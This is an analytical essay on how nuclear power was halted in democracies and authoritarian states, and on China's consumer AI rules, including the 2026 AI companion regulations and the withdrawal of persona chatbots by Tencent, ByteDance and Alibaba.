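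*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., *Joule*, 2020) is the most careful recent study. It found that 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, rather than from materials, equipment or the labour that installed them. IFP reports that the study attributed at least 30% of the increase to regulation. The 72% figure does not measure regulation's share, because a badly managed project also needs more engineers and supervisors.

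For an earlier period, IFP cites a 1980 estimate that new regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. In Gielecki and Hewlett's figures, actual costs rose by 277% between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75. The periods do not match exactly, but the two figures together suggest that regulation caused almost two-thirds of the increase. A reasonable estimate of regulation's share of the increase over the whole period is therefore between a third and two-thirds.

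Fear was behind only some of this regulation, because early designers had missed real dangers. They did not consider earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and they thought a meltdown extremely unlikely until Three Mile Island had one after relatively few years of reactor operation. The economist Linda Cohen, whose 1979 study Benson summarises, found that hearing officers rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections from opponents. Yet permits took about 11 months longer when opponents raised doubts about accidents. She concluded that the regulators were unsure whether the reactors were safe.

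Public fear probably mattered more in keeping the rules strict. Safety research in the late 1970s found that emergency cooling worked better than expected, but according to Bernard Cohen, the NRC did not relax its requirements in response. The protests over one millirem of radiation a year suggest that the public would have opposed relaxing them.

Fear-driven regulation therefore explains the length of the stall better than its beginning. Slower growth in electricity demand and expensive borrowing would have ended the boom of the early 1970s and made the 1973 forecast wrong under almost any rules. With stable rules and fewer backfits, though, American utilities would probably have kept building a few reactors in the 1980s and 1990s, and the country would not have lost the ability to build them.

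## How democracies and authoritarian states halted nuclear power

The American stall happened in a democracy, but one country's history is not enough to tell whether democracy helped cause it. In 1985 democracies had 294 of the world's 363 working reactors. Today China alone has nearly half of the reactors under construction, while most Western democracies build few or none. This shift is weaker evidence than it seems that democracies halt technologies and authoritarian states do not, partly because authoritarian states have halted nuclear programmes too, and partly because the main study supporting that claim counts reactors when they open rather than when someone decides to build them.

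### Chernobyl and the number of reactors

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power station. They classed a country as a democracy if it scored at least 8 out of 10 in 1985 on Polity IV, a standard rating of political systems, which gave 15 democracies and 19 other countries. They then estimated how far the yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors fell after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986.

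| What the estimate allows for | Change in democracies (reactors per country per year) | Change in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries | −0.70 | +0.01 |
| Fixed differences and national income | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Fixed differences and each country's own trend | −1.01 | −0.30 |

Democracies slowed down more in every version of the comparison. But they had also been building faster, which gave them more room to slow down. A country that adds one reactor every ten years cannot slow down by one reactor a year. The study also classifies each country by its political system in 1985, so it counts all of South Korea's reactors as growth outside the democracies, even though South Korea held free elections from 1987 and built most of its reactors after that.

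Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the study, passes on its estimate that the world has 389 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl. Multiplying the average fall for all countries by the number of countries and the years since the accident gives the same figure:

0.301 × 34 × 38 ≈ 389

The estimate therefore assumes that, without the accident, countries would have kept adding reactors at the old pace for 38 years. France alone makes this doubtful, because by the late 1980s it already got most of its electricity from reactors and had little room for more. Makarin and colleagues also estimate that people lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because the additional reactors were not built. This figure depends on the same assumption, and they warn readers not to take it literally.

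The blog post also claims that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States, and that Three Mile Island had very little effect. This seems to contradict the American record, in which orders had collapsed by 1975 and stopped in 1978, but the two accounts measure different things. Suppose that utilities order ten reactors a year until 1974 and none afterwards, and that each reactor takes twelve years to open. A chart of operating reactors would show the number rising by ten a year until 1986, the year of Chernobyl, and then levelling off, although utilities had stopped ordering reactors twelve years earlier.

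American companies finished more than twenty reactors after Chernobyl, all of which they had ordered by 1973. Makarin and colleagues count 90 American reactors in 1985, and 104 were still running in 2012, so the accident did not stop companies from finishing reactors they had already ordered. *Nuclear Power Worldwide* (Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of reactors on which construction begins each year around the world has been falling since 1975, before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

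Chernobyl may still have had a large effect. It clearly changed policy in several European countries, and it could have discouraged orders that would otherwise have come in the 1990s. To test this, a study would have to count orders or construction starts and compare them with what utilities were planning in early 1986.

### Campaign money, newspapers and miners

Makarin and colleagues attribute the slowdown in democracies to the influence of fossil-fuel companies, which had always had a reason to oppose nuclear power and could now use the public's fear of it. They test this explanation in the United States using donations by 381 fossil-fuel companies and 37,203 individual votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014.

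Members of Congress who received more fossil-fuel money became more likely to vote against nuclear power only after Chernobyl, most clearly on bills where between 40% and 60% voted yes. Fossil-fuel companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to those of other companies in the 1986 election cycle, and were about 49% higher over the following decade, though both estimates are only just distinguishable from chance. The 1986 increase came from companies that had not given before, since those already giving did not give noticeably more. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, donations rose by about 145%.

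The price of oil collapsed in early 1986, which gave oil companies other reasons to spend money in Washington. The timing of the first increase is therefore weak evidence about Chernobyl. The voting result is harder to dismiss because it compares each member's votes at different times. But companies may have given money to members who were already turning against nuclear power.

The study also covers the three largest daily newspapers in each state. Papers that had carried 10% more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published about 2% more anti-nuclear articles after it. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy extra advertisements, so if money influenced the coverage, it did so because editors knew who their regular advertisers were. Papers in coal and oil regions also have readers who work in those industries, which could produce the same pattern.

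The best comparison comes from Britain, where mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. After Chernobyl, these members each made about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year than before, relative to their colleagues. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and those sponsored by mining unions did not start talking more about health or clean water. The mining-sponsored members are therefore unlikely to have simply become more worried about public safety.

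This evidence shows fairly convincingly that an accident gives an industry's rivals an opportunity. It does not show that democracy is to blame, because the study has no matching evidence from authoritarian states, where a coal ministry may lobby just as hard in private. The study also does not link any vote to a reactor that went unbuilt, and in the United States there was little new investment left to prevent by 1986. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), reports that democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves slowed down more than others, which fits both the lobbying explanation and the simpler one that they needed reactors less.

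### Which countries start, and how fast they build

A second test of democracy's effect is which countries adopt nuclear power at all. *Democratic quality and nuclear power* (Neumann, Sorge and colleagues, 2020) used data on 166 countries from 1960 to 2017 to model how a country's chance of introducing nuclear power relates to how democratic it is and whether it has nuclear weapons. Less democratic countries were more likely to introduce nuclear power. Countries with at least one warhead were more likely to keep using nuclear power than to have no nuclear power.

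This evidence is about starting nuclear power, not halting it. The pattern has also changed over time. Sorge and colleagues point out in a companion report that several early adopters were democracies, including France, Finland and West Germany. By contrast, the four countries building their first nuclear power station in 2020 were Bangladesh, Belarus, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Sorge and colleagues suggest that such governments can go ahead because they face no critical debate in parliament or the press.

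The supplier also matters. Russia's state nuclear company was building three of the four, and Russia agreed to finance 90% of the $12.65 billion cost of the Bangladeshi plant. Sorge and colleagues think Russia offers such terms for geopolitical reasons. If it prefers to offer them to governments it finds easy to deal with, less democratic countries would get more reactors even if they wanted them no more than democracies did. Sorge and colleagues also regard nuclear power as uneconomic everywhere, which a government short of gas might dispute, and so think its adoption needs a political explanation.

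A country can also build reactors so slowly that the result is similar to a halt. Benson's *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) studies the time from first concrete to commercial operation for all commercial reactors completed by April 2021. The average was 7.4 years. East Asian countries averaged 5.5 years, with much less variation.

Benson attributes longer lead times to decentralisation, meaning how much power regional and local governments have. A reactor's risks fall on the people who live near it, while its benefits are spread across the country, so local politicians have good reason to oppose reactors that national politicians support. Lead times averaged about 18 months longer in federal countries than in unitary ones. After controlling for recorded design features, such as size and cooling system, a one standard deviation increase in decentralisation was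 associated with a 9.5% longer lead time, or about eight months for a typical large reactor.

The effect disappears in the strictest test, when Benson compares only reactors of the same model. This may be because companies built most models in only one country or a few similar ones, which leaves little to compare. Or decentralised countries may have chosen designs that were slower to build for reasons missing from the data. Benson says the evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is true.

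Some countries also fit the pattern badly. Japan is slightly more decentralised than average on Benson's scale, yet its reactors took only 4.7 years to build. India is one of the most decentralised countries in the sample, yet it became steadily faster at building its own reactor design. China scores well above Japan, South Korea and Taiwan because its provinces and cities have considerable powers, so authoritarian states are not necessarily centralised.

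Benson finds no clear effect of democracy itself, and says these methods could not identify one if it existed. An earlier study by Csereklyei and colleagues, which Benson reviews, found that full democracies and full autocracies both built reactors faster than the countries in between, though with large margins of error. Lead times are also available only for reactors that were finished. Benson judges the bias from abandoned projects to be negligible, but the data exclude any reactor that a protest stopped before the first concrete was poured.

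Japanese utilities dropped close to half of the sites they proposed because of local opposition, according to research by Daniel Aldrich that Benson summarises. The remaining sites were in communities that had agreed to host a reactor, often in return for generous payments, and construction there was quick. American opponents could intervene later in the process. The Diablo Canyon plant in California was essentially complete in 1973 but did not enter commercial service until 1985, after major work to protect it from earthquakes.

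### Four democracies

In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of twelve years, undoing much of a phase-out that Social Democrats and Greens had made law in 2002. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension for three months and ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. Two weeks later the Greens won control of Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Merkel's party had governed since the 1950s. The pause became a phase-out at the end of June, when the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of a gas shortage.

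Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that the closures after Fukushima cost Germany between three and eight billion euros a year, mainly because power stations burned more fossil fuel, which polluted the air. The pause let the government reverse its recent change of mind about closing the reactors. The wish to close them was older than the pause, since the 2002 law would have closed them at about the same time.

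Italian governments closed all four of the country's nuclear plants after a referendum in November 1987, although it had not asked whether to close them. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) describes what voters did decide. They took away a national committee's power to choose a site when the local council did not decide, ended payments to councils that hosted nuclear or coal plants, and barred the state electricity company from nuclear projects abroad. The paper suggests that leading politicians were glad of an excuse to close the plants, because the nuclear programme had run into obstacles they could not overcome. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, about 94% of voters rejected the plan in a second referendum in June 2011, three months after Fukushima.

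Japan shut down all its reactors without passing a law against nuclear power. It had 54 before the Fukushima accident. Each had to stop for inspection about every thirteen months, and once a reactor stopped, its owner could not get permission to restart it. By May 2012 none was running. Two restarted for a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power again until August 2015. By the end of 2025, fourteen reactors had restarted under stricter rules, several of them after long court cases. The owner of the Fukushima plant restarted one of its other reactors in January 2026, nearly fifteen years after the accident. Most of the old fleet was still closed or being decommissioned.

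France kept completing reactors after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but even there construction slowed. By Benson's count, reactors begun before 1980 took an average of 6.2 years to build, and later ones took 9.0. France started no reactors between 1991 and 2007, mainly because it had enough. The reactor it began at Flamanville in 2007 first supplied the grid in December 2024. A 2015 law set a target of cutting nuclear power to half of French electricity, but parliament dropped the target in 2023 before it had much effect.

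Voters had some influence in these countries. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that Swedes in districts with more fallout from Chernobyl were more likely to vote for the anti-nuclear Greens, after adjusting for the districts' earlier views on nuclear power. Rain determined where most of the fallout landed, so this is unusually good evidence that a nuclear accident changes how people vote. Yet France and Finland, which are also democracies, went on to build more reactors. Finland did so even though the share of people there with a negative view of nuclear power had risen from 32% to 44% after Chernobyl.

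### Authoritarian programmes that stopped

The Soviet Union's nuclear programme continued for several years after Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history. The authorities waited 36 hours before telling local residents about the accident, and at first they planned to keep expanding the programme. Opposition became effective only as Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms allowed people to organise, publish and vote. Local campaigns then stopped one project after another. The Ukrainian parliament, elected in 1990 in the republic's first competitive election, banned new reactors that summer.

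Chernobyl's separate effect on Soviet reactor construction cannot be determined because the Soviet state collapsed so soon afterward. In Benson's data, Soviet reactors that were under construction during both events took about 32% longer to build. Most of those under construction during Chernobyl but finished before the collapse were built quickly. The accident cannot have sped up construction, and Benson attributes this pattern to which reactors happened to be nearly complete in 1986.

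The Philippines completed a nuclear power station at Bataan under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. Marcos fell in February 1986, Chernobyl exploded in April, and the new government closed the plant before it had produced any electricity. *When Power Becomes a Liability*, a newsletter post by jlovering, a former researcher at the Breakthrough Institute, argues that Filipinos rejected the plant largely because they saw it as the dictator's project. The new government sued the plant's American builder, Westinghouse, accusing it of bribing the Marcos regime, but a jury cleared the company in 1993. The post also claims that, in general, authoritarian rule delays opposition and makes it stronger once people can speak.

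Several other countries fit this pattern. Poland abandoned its first nuclear plant as communist rule ended, and Spain's first Socialist government after the Franco dictatorship stopped work on five reactors in 1984. In Taiwan, opposition to reactors grew alongside opposition to one-party rule but took much longer to succeed. The Democratic Progressive Party came to power in 2016 promising to end nuclear power by 2025, and closed the last reactor on schedule. South Korea is the main exception. It also became a democracy in the late 1980s but kept building reactors, although a county with new powers delayed one project in the 1990s by cancelling its permits.

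In each of these cases, the decision to halt nuclear power came when the authoritarian regime was losing control or had already gone. If these cases count as halts by authoritarian states, such halts have been fairly common, but they are better evidence of what happens to a technology when an authoritarian state opens up than of what its rulers would choose.

### China after Fukushima

China is the only one of these cases where rulers in full control suspended a large nuclear programme. On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant and within days of Merkel's announcement, the State Council, China's cabinet, stopped approving new plants. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* reports that the government had already approved about 34 reactors, of which 26 were under construction. Inspectors checked these, but work on them continued. Four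 approved reactors that were due to start that year were delayed.

The inspections ended in October 2011. Approvals resumed in October 2012, after a nineteen-month suspension, once the State Council had accepted a new safety plan. Unusually, it had invited public comments on the plan. China's suspension ended fairly soon even though it had no set end date, whereas Germany's three-month pause became permanent. The Chinese government faced no election, and its growing economy was short of clean electricity. Officials also only had to write and approve a plan, which was a task they could finish.

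China did not end its halt on inland reactors. Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, it had planned to build reactors inland as well as on the coast. Afterward, officials worried that an inland plant might pollute a river or run short of cooling water in a drought. Yurman reports that 31 inland reactors have preliminary approval but that none has started construction. The moratorium on inland plants was still in place in August 2024, according to *China is building half of the world’s new nuclear power* (Bernardi and Huang, 2024). All the sites that the government approved in July 2026 are in coastal provinces.

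China has consequently built much less than it once expected to. Before Fukushima, official projections reached 70–80 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 and 200 by 2030. It had 51 in 2020, and the target for 2030 is now 110. Sixth Tone calls the accident the most important reason for the shortfall, but it was not the only one. In January 2011, two months before the accident, a government research office had already warned that the country was planning more reactors than its suppliers and inspectors could safely handle. According to CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*, China has missed its nuclear targets in each of the last three five-year plans.

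Even so, China is building nuclear power on a larger scale than any other country. It has 64 operable reactors and 39 under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's 2026 summary, *China*. Lin (2026) reports in *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* that the State Council approved eight more on 31 July 2026, bringing the total approved since 2022 to 49. Each of the eight should cost about $3 billion. Between 2012 and 2021, Chinese reactors took about six years to build, compared with a world average of about nine, according to figures cited by the U.S. Energy Information Administration. China's nuclear capacity overtook France's in the summer of 2026.

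Local opposition in China seldom succeeds. Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* attributes this to repression and to provincial governments that want the tax revenue and the heat for their cities. In one exception, a local government's opposition has suspended a plan for two small reactors at Gulei, on the coast of Fujian province. The inland moratorium may show that Chinese leaders can hold back a technology for a long time when they think the risk is real, but they gave up little by doing so, because the coast had plenty of sites and most of the demand.

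### How long halts last

The table lists some of the better-known halts, counted from the decision that began each one.

| Place | What stopped | Dates | How it ended, or where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Approval of new plants | 2011–2012 | The government accepted a new safety plan |
| Ukraine | New reactors | 1990–1993 | Severe power shortages |
| South Korea | Planned new reactors | 2017–2022 | A new president revived them |
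| Finland | Approval of a fifth reactor | 1993–2002 | Parliament voted again |
| Belgium | New reactors, with a phase-out of old ones | 2003–2025 | Parliament repealed the law |
| Sweden | New reactors, with a phase-out of old ones | 1980–2010 | Parliament allowed replacements |
| United States | Construction permits | 1978–2012 | The regulator licensed Vogtle |
| Illinois | New reactors | 1987–2023 | The state allowed small reactors, then large ones in 2025 |
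| Philippines | The Bataan plant | Since 1986 | It has never operated |
| Italy | All nuclear power | Since 1987 | The government drafted a law to allow reactors in 2025 |
| China | Inland plants | Since 2011 | Still in force in August 2024 |
| Germany | All nuclear power | Since 2011 | The last reactors closed in 2023 |

The democratic halts that have ended lasted between five and thirty-six years. This range probably overstates the typical length, because pauses of only a few months are easily forgotten. Even so, halts of more than ten years are not unusual in democracies. The two Chinese entries, one short and one long, are too few to establish a typical length for authoritarian states.

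Most of these halts ended when a country ran short of energy or changed its government. Ukraine lifted its ban during an economic collapse. Armenia closed its only nuclear plant after an earthquake in 1988, then reopened one of the plant's two reactors in 1995 after winters with only a few hours of electricity a day. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made gas expensive and did much to change opinion in Belgium and elsewhere. Taiwan's power stations burned 34% more gas in 2025 than in 2019, and there is now an effort to restart some of its closed reactors. In a referendum in August 2025, about three-quarters of voters supported restarting one plant, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

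Competition with other countries seems to have done little to end halts until recently. Swedes could watch Finland build a reactor, and Germans could buy French nuclear electricity, without much pressure to follow either country. Halting nuclear power leaves a country with more expensive electricity or dirtier air, but it does not let neighbouring countries dominate it.

Lifting a ban on new reactors does not by itself revive a nuclear industry. Sweden allowed new reactors in 2010, but by the end of 2025 nobody had begun to build one, and owners had closed four old ones. A halt is easiest to reverse when the equipment is still there. Japan could therefore restart reactors that had stood idle for a decade, but Germany is dismantling its plants and would mostly have to build new ones.

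Halts can also keep old equipment in use. Makarin and colleagues found that the average age of reactors in democracies rose after Chernobyl, because countries that built no replacements ran existing plants beyond their planned retirement dates. Reactors of that age had more incidents. Halts meant to improve safety may therefore have made the remaining reactors somewhat less safe, although there were also fewer reactors that could have an accident.

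### The American reforms

Opinion in the United States has recovered too. Gallup found 62% of Americans in favour of nuclear power in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by 393 votes to 13 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. The act cut licensing fees for new designs and told the NRC, the nuclear regulator, to work more efficiently. States run by Democrats, once the more hostile party, have also changed their policies. In 2022 California reversed its plan to close its last nuclear plant, and in 2025 New York's governor told the state power authority to build at least a gigawatt of new nuclear capacity.

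President Trump went much further in May 2025 with four executive orders. One gave the NRC at most eighteen months to decide on an application for a new reactor. It also directed the commission to reconsider the ALARA rule on radiation exposure and the assumption behind it that even the smallest dose carries some risk. In January 2026 the Department of Energy removed ALARA from its own rules, which cover its laboratories and the test reactors it can authorise without the NRC. Scrapping the rule may save less than its critics hope, since countries that built reactors cheaply had it too.

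The orders also included the complaint that two foreign countries, meaning Russia and China, had designed 87% of the reactors installed worldwide since 2017. So competition entered the argument more than forty years after American reactor orders stopped.

Data centres gave the reforms much of their urgency. American electricity demand had hardly grown for about fifteen years before AI companies began to seek very large amounts of round-the-clock power. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and the owner began work to restart it. Michigan offered up to $300 million to help restart Palisades, another closed plant. A restart avoids most of what made new reactors so expensive, but very few closed American plants are in good enough condition.

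The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected in late 2025 that officials and companies were using a supposed race for AI to justify weaker nuclear safety rules. It opposed looser radiation limits and political control of the regulator. It also criticised plans to have language models write safety documents for licence applications, because a plausible-looking mistake could go unnoticed. Benson's American data offer some support for its general worry, since longer reviews of operating licences were associated with fewer later incidents. New reactor designs also have little operating experience to make up for a shorter review.

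Even supporters of nuclear power worry about how the administration has done this. A few weeks after issuing the orders, Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. NRC rules must now go through the White House. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat who had backed the ADVANCE Act, said in January 2026 that the administration was putting American lives at risk. jlovering does not expect reactors to become unsafe in practice, but fears that voters will come to see them as Trump's project, as Filipinos saw Bataan as Marcos's. A later administration could undo the executive orders quickly, but the 2024 law would be harder to repeal because many members of both parties voted for it.

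New construction also depends on whether data centres' demand for electricity lasts. Fermi America, a company co-founded by a former energy secretary, reached a valuation of $13 billion before it had any revenue, based on its plans for a huge data centre with its own reactors. The project then fell behind, and its leaders lost their jobs. A utility that orders a large reactor now is betting that data centres will still need the electricity when the reactor opens in the late 2030s. American utilities made the same kind of bet on future demand in 1973.

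## What China restricts in consumer AI

China is building more reactors than any other country, and it was also the first to adopt detailed, binding rules on common uses of AI. The main rules cover services offered to the public and don't limit how capable a model a company may train, so they are weak evidence that an authoritarian state would be willing to halt the technology.

### From news feeds to chatbots

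China's first AI rules dealt with recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products each app user sees. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in August 2021, and the rules took effect in March 2022. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces them to the news app Toutiao, which picked different stories for each reader and so weakened the Communist Party's control over what counted as the day's main news. The rules required companies to let staff intervene in lists of popular topics so that promoted content matched "mainstream value orientations", and gave users the right to switch recommendations off.

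Some of the rules had other origins. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery apps endangered riders by dictating their routes and delivery times. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. Sheehan concludes that academics, journalists, companies and mid-level officials shape these regulations more than the top leaders do. Chinese rule-making is therefore less top-down than outsiders often assume, although the leadership can still overrule everyone else.

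The 2021 rules also created a registry of algorithms. A company must file basic information about any algorithm that can influence public opinion or help people organise, and must assess its security itself. Later rules have all relied on this registry.

Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. They cover text, images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. Providers may not produce fake news. They must check users' requests and the system's output, put a digital watermark in all output, and add a visible label to any that might mislead people.

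By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies were hurrying to build their own chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration proposed rules on generative AI in April 2023, and a revised version, called the interim measures, took effect on 15 August. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first decide whether the service could influence public opinion, as a general-purpose chatbot easily could. If so, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Angela Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a licence, which no other country required at the time. The regulator's staff also audit chatbots, mainly to check whether they respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025).

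Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it and use it for its own work without passing the review, which concerns what a chatbot may tell the public. Other laws still apply, including those on personal data.

### How the 2023 draft was loosened

The April 2023 draft was much stricter than the final text. The table combines comparisons from Zhang, Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* and the accounting firm PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023).

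| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Providers must ensure that training data and output are true and accurate | Providers must take reasonable steps to improve accuracy |
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months | No deadline, and other fixes are allowed |
| Users who misuse the service | Suspend or end their access, even for unethical conduct | Act only against illegal conduct, if necessary with just a warning |
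| Penalties | Fines and permanent closure of a service | Neither, unless another law provides for them |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Explicitly exempt |

The draft's accuracy requirement mattered most. Every language model sometimes produces false statements, so Singer and Sheehan call the standard "effectively impossible" to meet. If officials had enforced it literally, it would have been a de facto ban on public chatbots. China's regulator dropped it within three months, after scholars published objections and companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied against it. This is contrary to Matthew Barnett's expectation that governments will keep such standards.

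### The companion rules of 2026

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other government bodies published rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation of the full text by the law firm City-Yuwa. The rules apply to any service for the public in mainland China that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. This includes comfort, company and support by text, voice, image or video.

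The rules exclude customer service bots, question-answering tools, work assistants, educational services and research tools, as long as they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. Coverage depends on how a service behaves, so a language tutor that also acted as a user's boyfriend would probably be covered. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) advises that the rules probably do not cover internal use or research and development, because neither involves the public.

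The strictest provisions protect minors. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, or any other simulated intimate relationship. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any other kind of companion. Companies must try to identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and regular reminders that the companion is not real. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, block particular characters and limit spending.

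Adults may still have a virtual partner, but the provider may not flatter them so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. If a user shows signs of dependence or addiction, the provider must use a pop-up or something equally noticeable to tell them that an AI is producing the conversation. The text also requires the service to remind every user of the time after each two hours of continuous use, although some summaries, including Latham & Watkins', say this applies only to dependent users. When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly and not try to prolong the conversation.

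Providers must also watch for emergencies. If a user becomes extremely distressed, the companion must respond calmly and encourage the person to seek help. If the user appears to be at risk of suicide or is losing a large amount of money, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it has to collect at sign-up. To comply, a company will need to monitor very private conversations closely, even though the same rules require it to protect users' privacy.

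A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when it launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing one, and again once the service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment exists. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone has been seriously harmed. An order to close the service would be a much greater threat to a large company.

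Chinese officials had reasons to worry about companion bots. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Xinhua is a state news agency and was explaining a government policy, but the worry is not limited to China. American families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over similar harms.

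### What the companies withdrew

Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, two weeks before the rules took effect. ByteDance and Alibaba announced the following weekend that they would withdraw theirs. Users of ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had been able to create "agents", meaning chatbots with a name, a personality and a style of speech. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) distinguishes these from agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking, which were not affected.

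Qwen's notice gave 10 July as the last day for human-like and user-created agents and 15 July for its other agents. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that users would then lose access to their past conversations. Doubao closed its agents on 15 July but let users view and export their chats until 15 October, when it would permanently delete them. It also offered to move characters to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app.

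Some users were distraught. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a student who had talked to her Doubao companion for more than five hours a day and said it had pulled her out of a "spiral of self-doubt". Another woman had exchanged over 35,000 messages with an AI copy of her former boyfriend. She admitted that it had become an addiction and made it harder to move on, which are the kinds of harm regulators were worried about. She joined a group of users campaigning for their rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a replacement on another platform, but no replacement felt the same.

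The rules did not require any of these withdrawals. They do not order companies to remove user-created characters or delete conversations, and they require providers to let users copy their chat records. ByteDance directed its users to one of its own companion apps, which is the strongest evidence that companions remained legal. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that other companion apps gained users from Doubao and Qwen after 15 July and began to check their identity.

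The companies also removed tutors, writing partners and task-specific assistants, many of which the rules would have exempted. Removing every agent was easier than sorting them one by one. Doubao had more than eight million agents in May 2024, when it had 26 million monthly users. By June 2026 it had 382 million users.

Even so, the rules almost certainly prompted the withdrawals. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", but three competitors are unlikely to have dropped the same feature within about two weeks by chance. Keeping it could have meant collecting emergency contacts and checking ages across some of the country's largest apps. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, find that the rules do not clearly define their key concepts or which companies they cover, which would give a cautious company another reason to withdraw. Officials may also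 have issued an unpublished instruction, though no evidence of one has emerged.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an industry observer who thought the companies wanted both to comply with the rules and to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects. Shanghai's internet regulator also announced on 26 June that it had removed more than 14,000 user-created agents. Agents on some platforms had impersonated official bodies or promoted gambling.

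Doubao had not restored the feature by early September, when the woman with the copied boyfriend said she would gladly pay to have it back. There is no sign that Qwen or Yuanbao has restored theirs either. This resembles a very small-scale de facto ban, but only the biggest companies dropped the feature, because the makers of specialised companion apps were willing to do the extra work.

### Does control come and go in cycles?

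Singer and Sheehan, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, explain Chinese AI policy as a cycle. When the leaders feel that China is behind in technology and the economy is weak, they loosen control to encourage growth. When they feel strong, they tighten it again. The account divides the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How the leadership saw China's position | Policy |
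|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind in technology, but with steady growth | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong in AI, and growth of 8.4% in 2021 | A crackdown on technology companies, and the first two sets of AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Overtaken by ChatGPT, with growth down to 3.1% in 2022 | Looser rules on generative AI, and no general AI law |
| Since early 2025 | Strong in AI again after DeepSeek's success, but with a weak economy | Uncertain, with early signs of tightening |

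The account explains well why the 2023 draft was softened. It is less convincing about the timing of the rules, because regulations take years to prepare. Sheehan's own earlier study finds that concerns about recommendation algorithms and deepfakes moved through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, when policy was supposedly at its most relaxed. The leaders' confidence may have affected when the rules came out more than whether officials wanted them.

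The companion rules seem to fit the prediction that confidence would bring tighter control. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) lists them with three other measures from the same few weeks in spring 2026: new procedures for ethical review of AI, safety standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on virtual humans. The ethics procedures may extend further than the others, since they apply to organisations whose AI work could pose ethical risks, and some high-risk projects need a review by outside experts.

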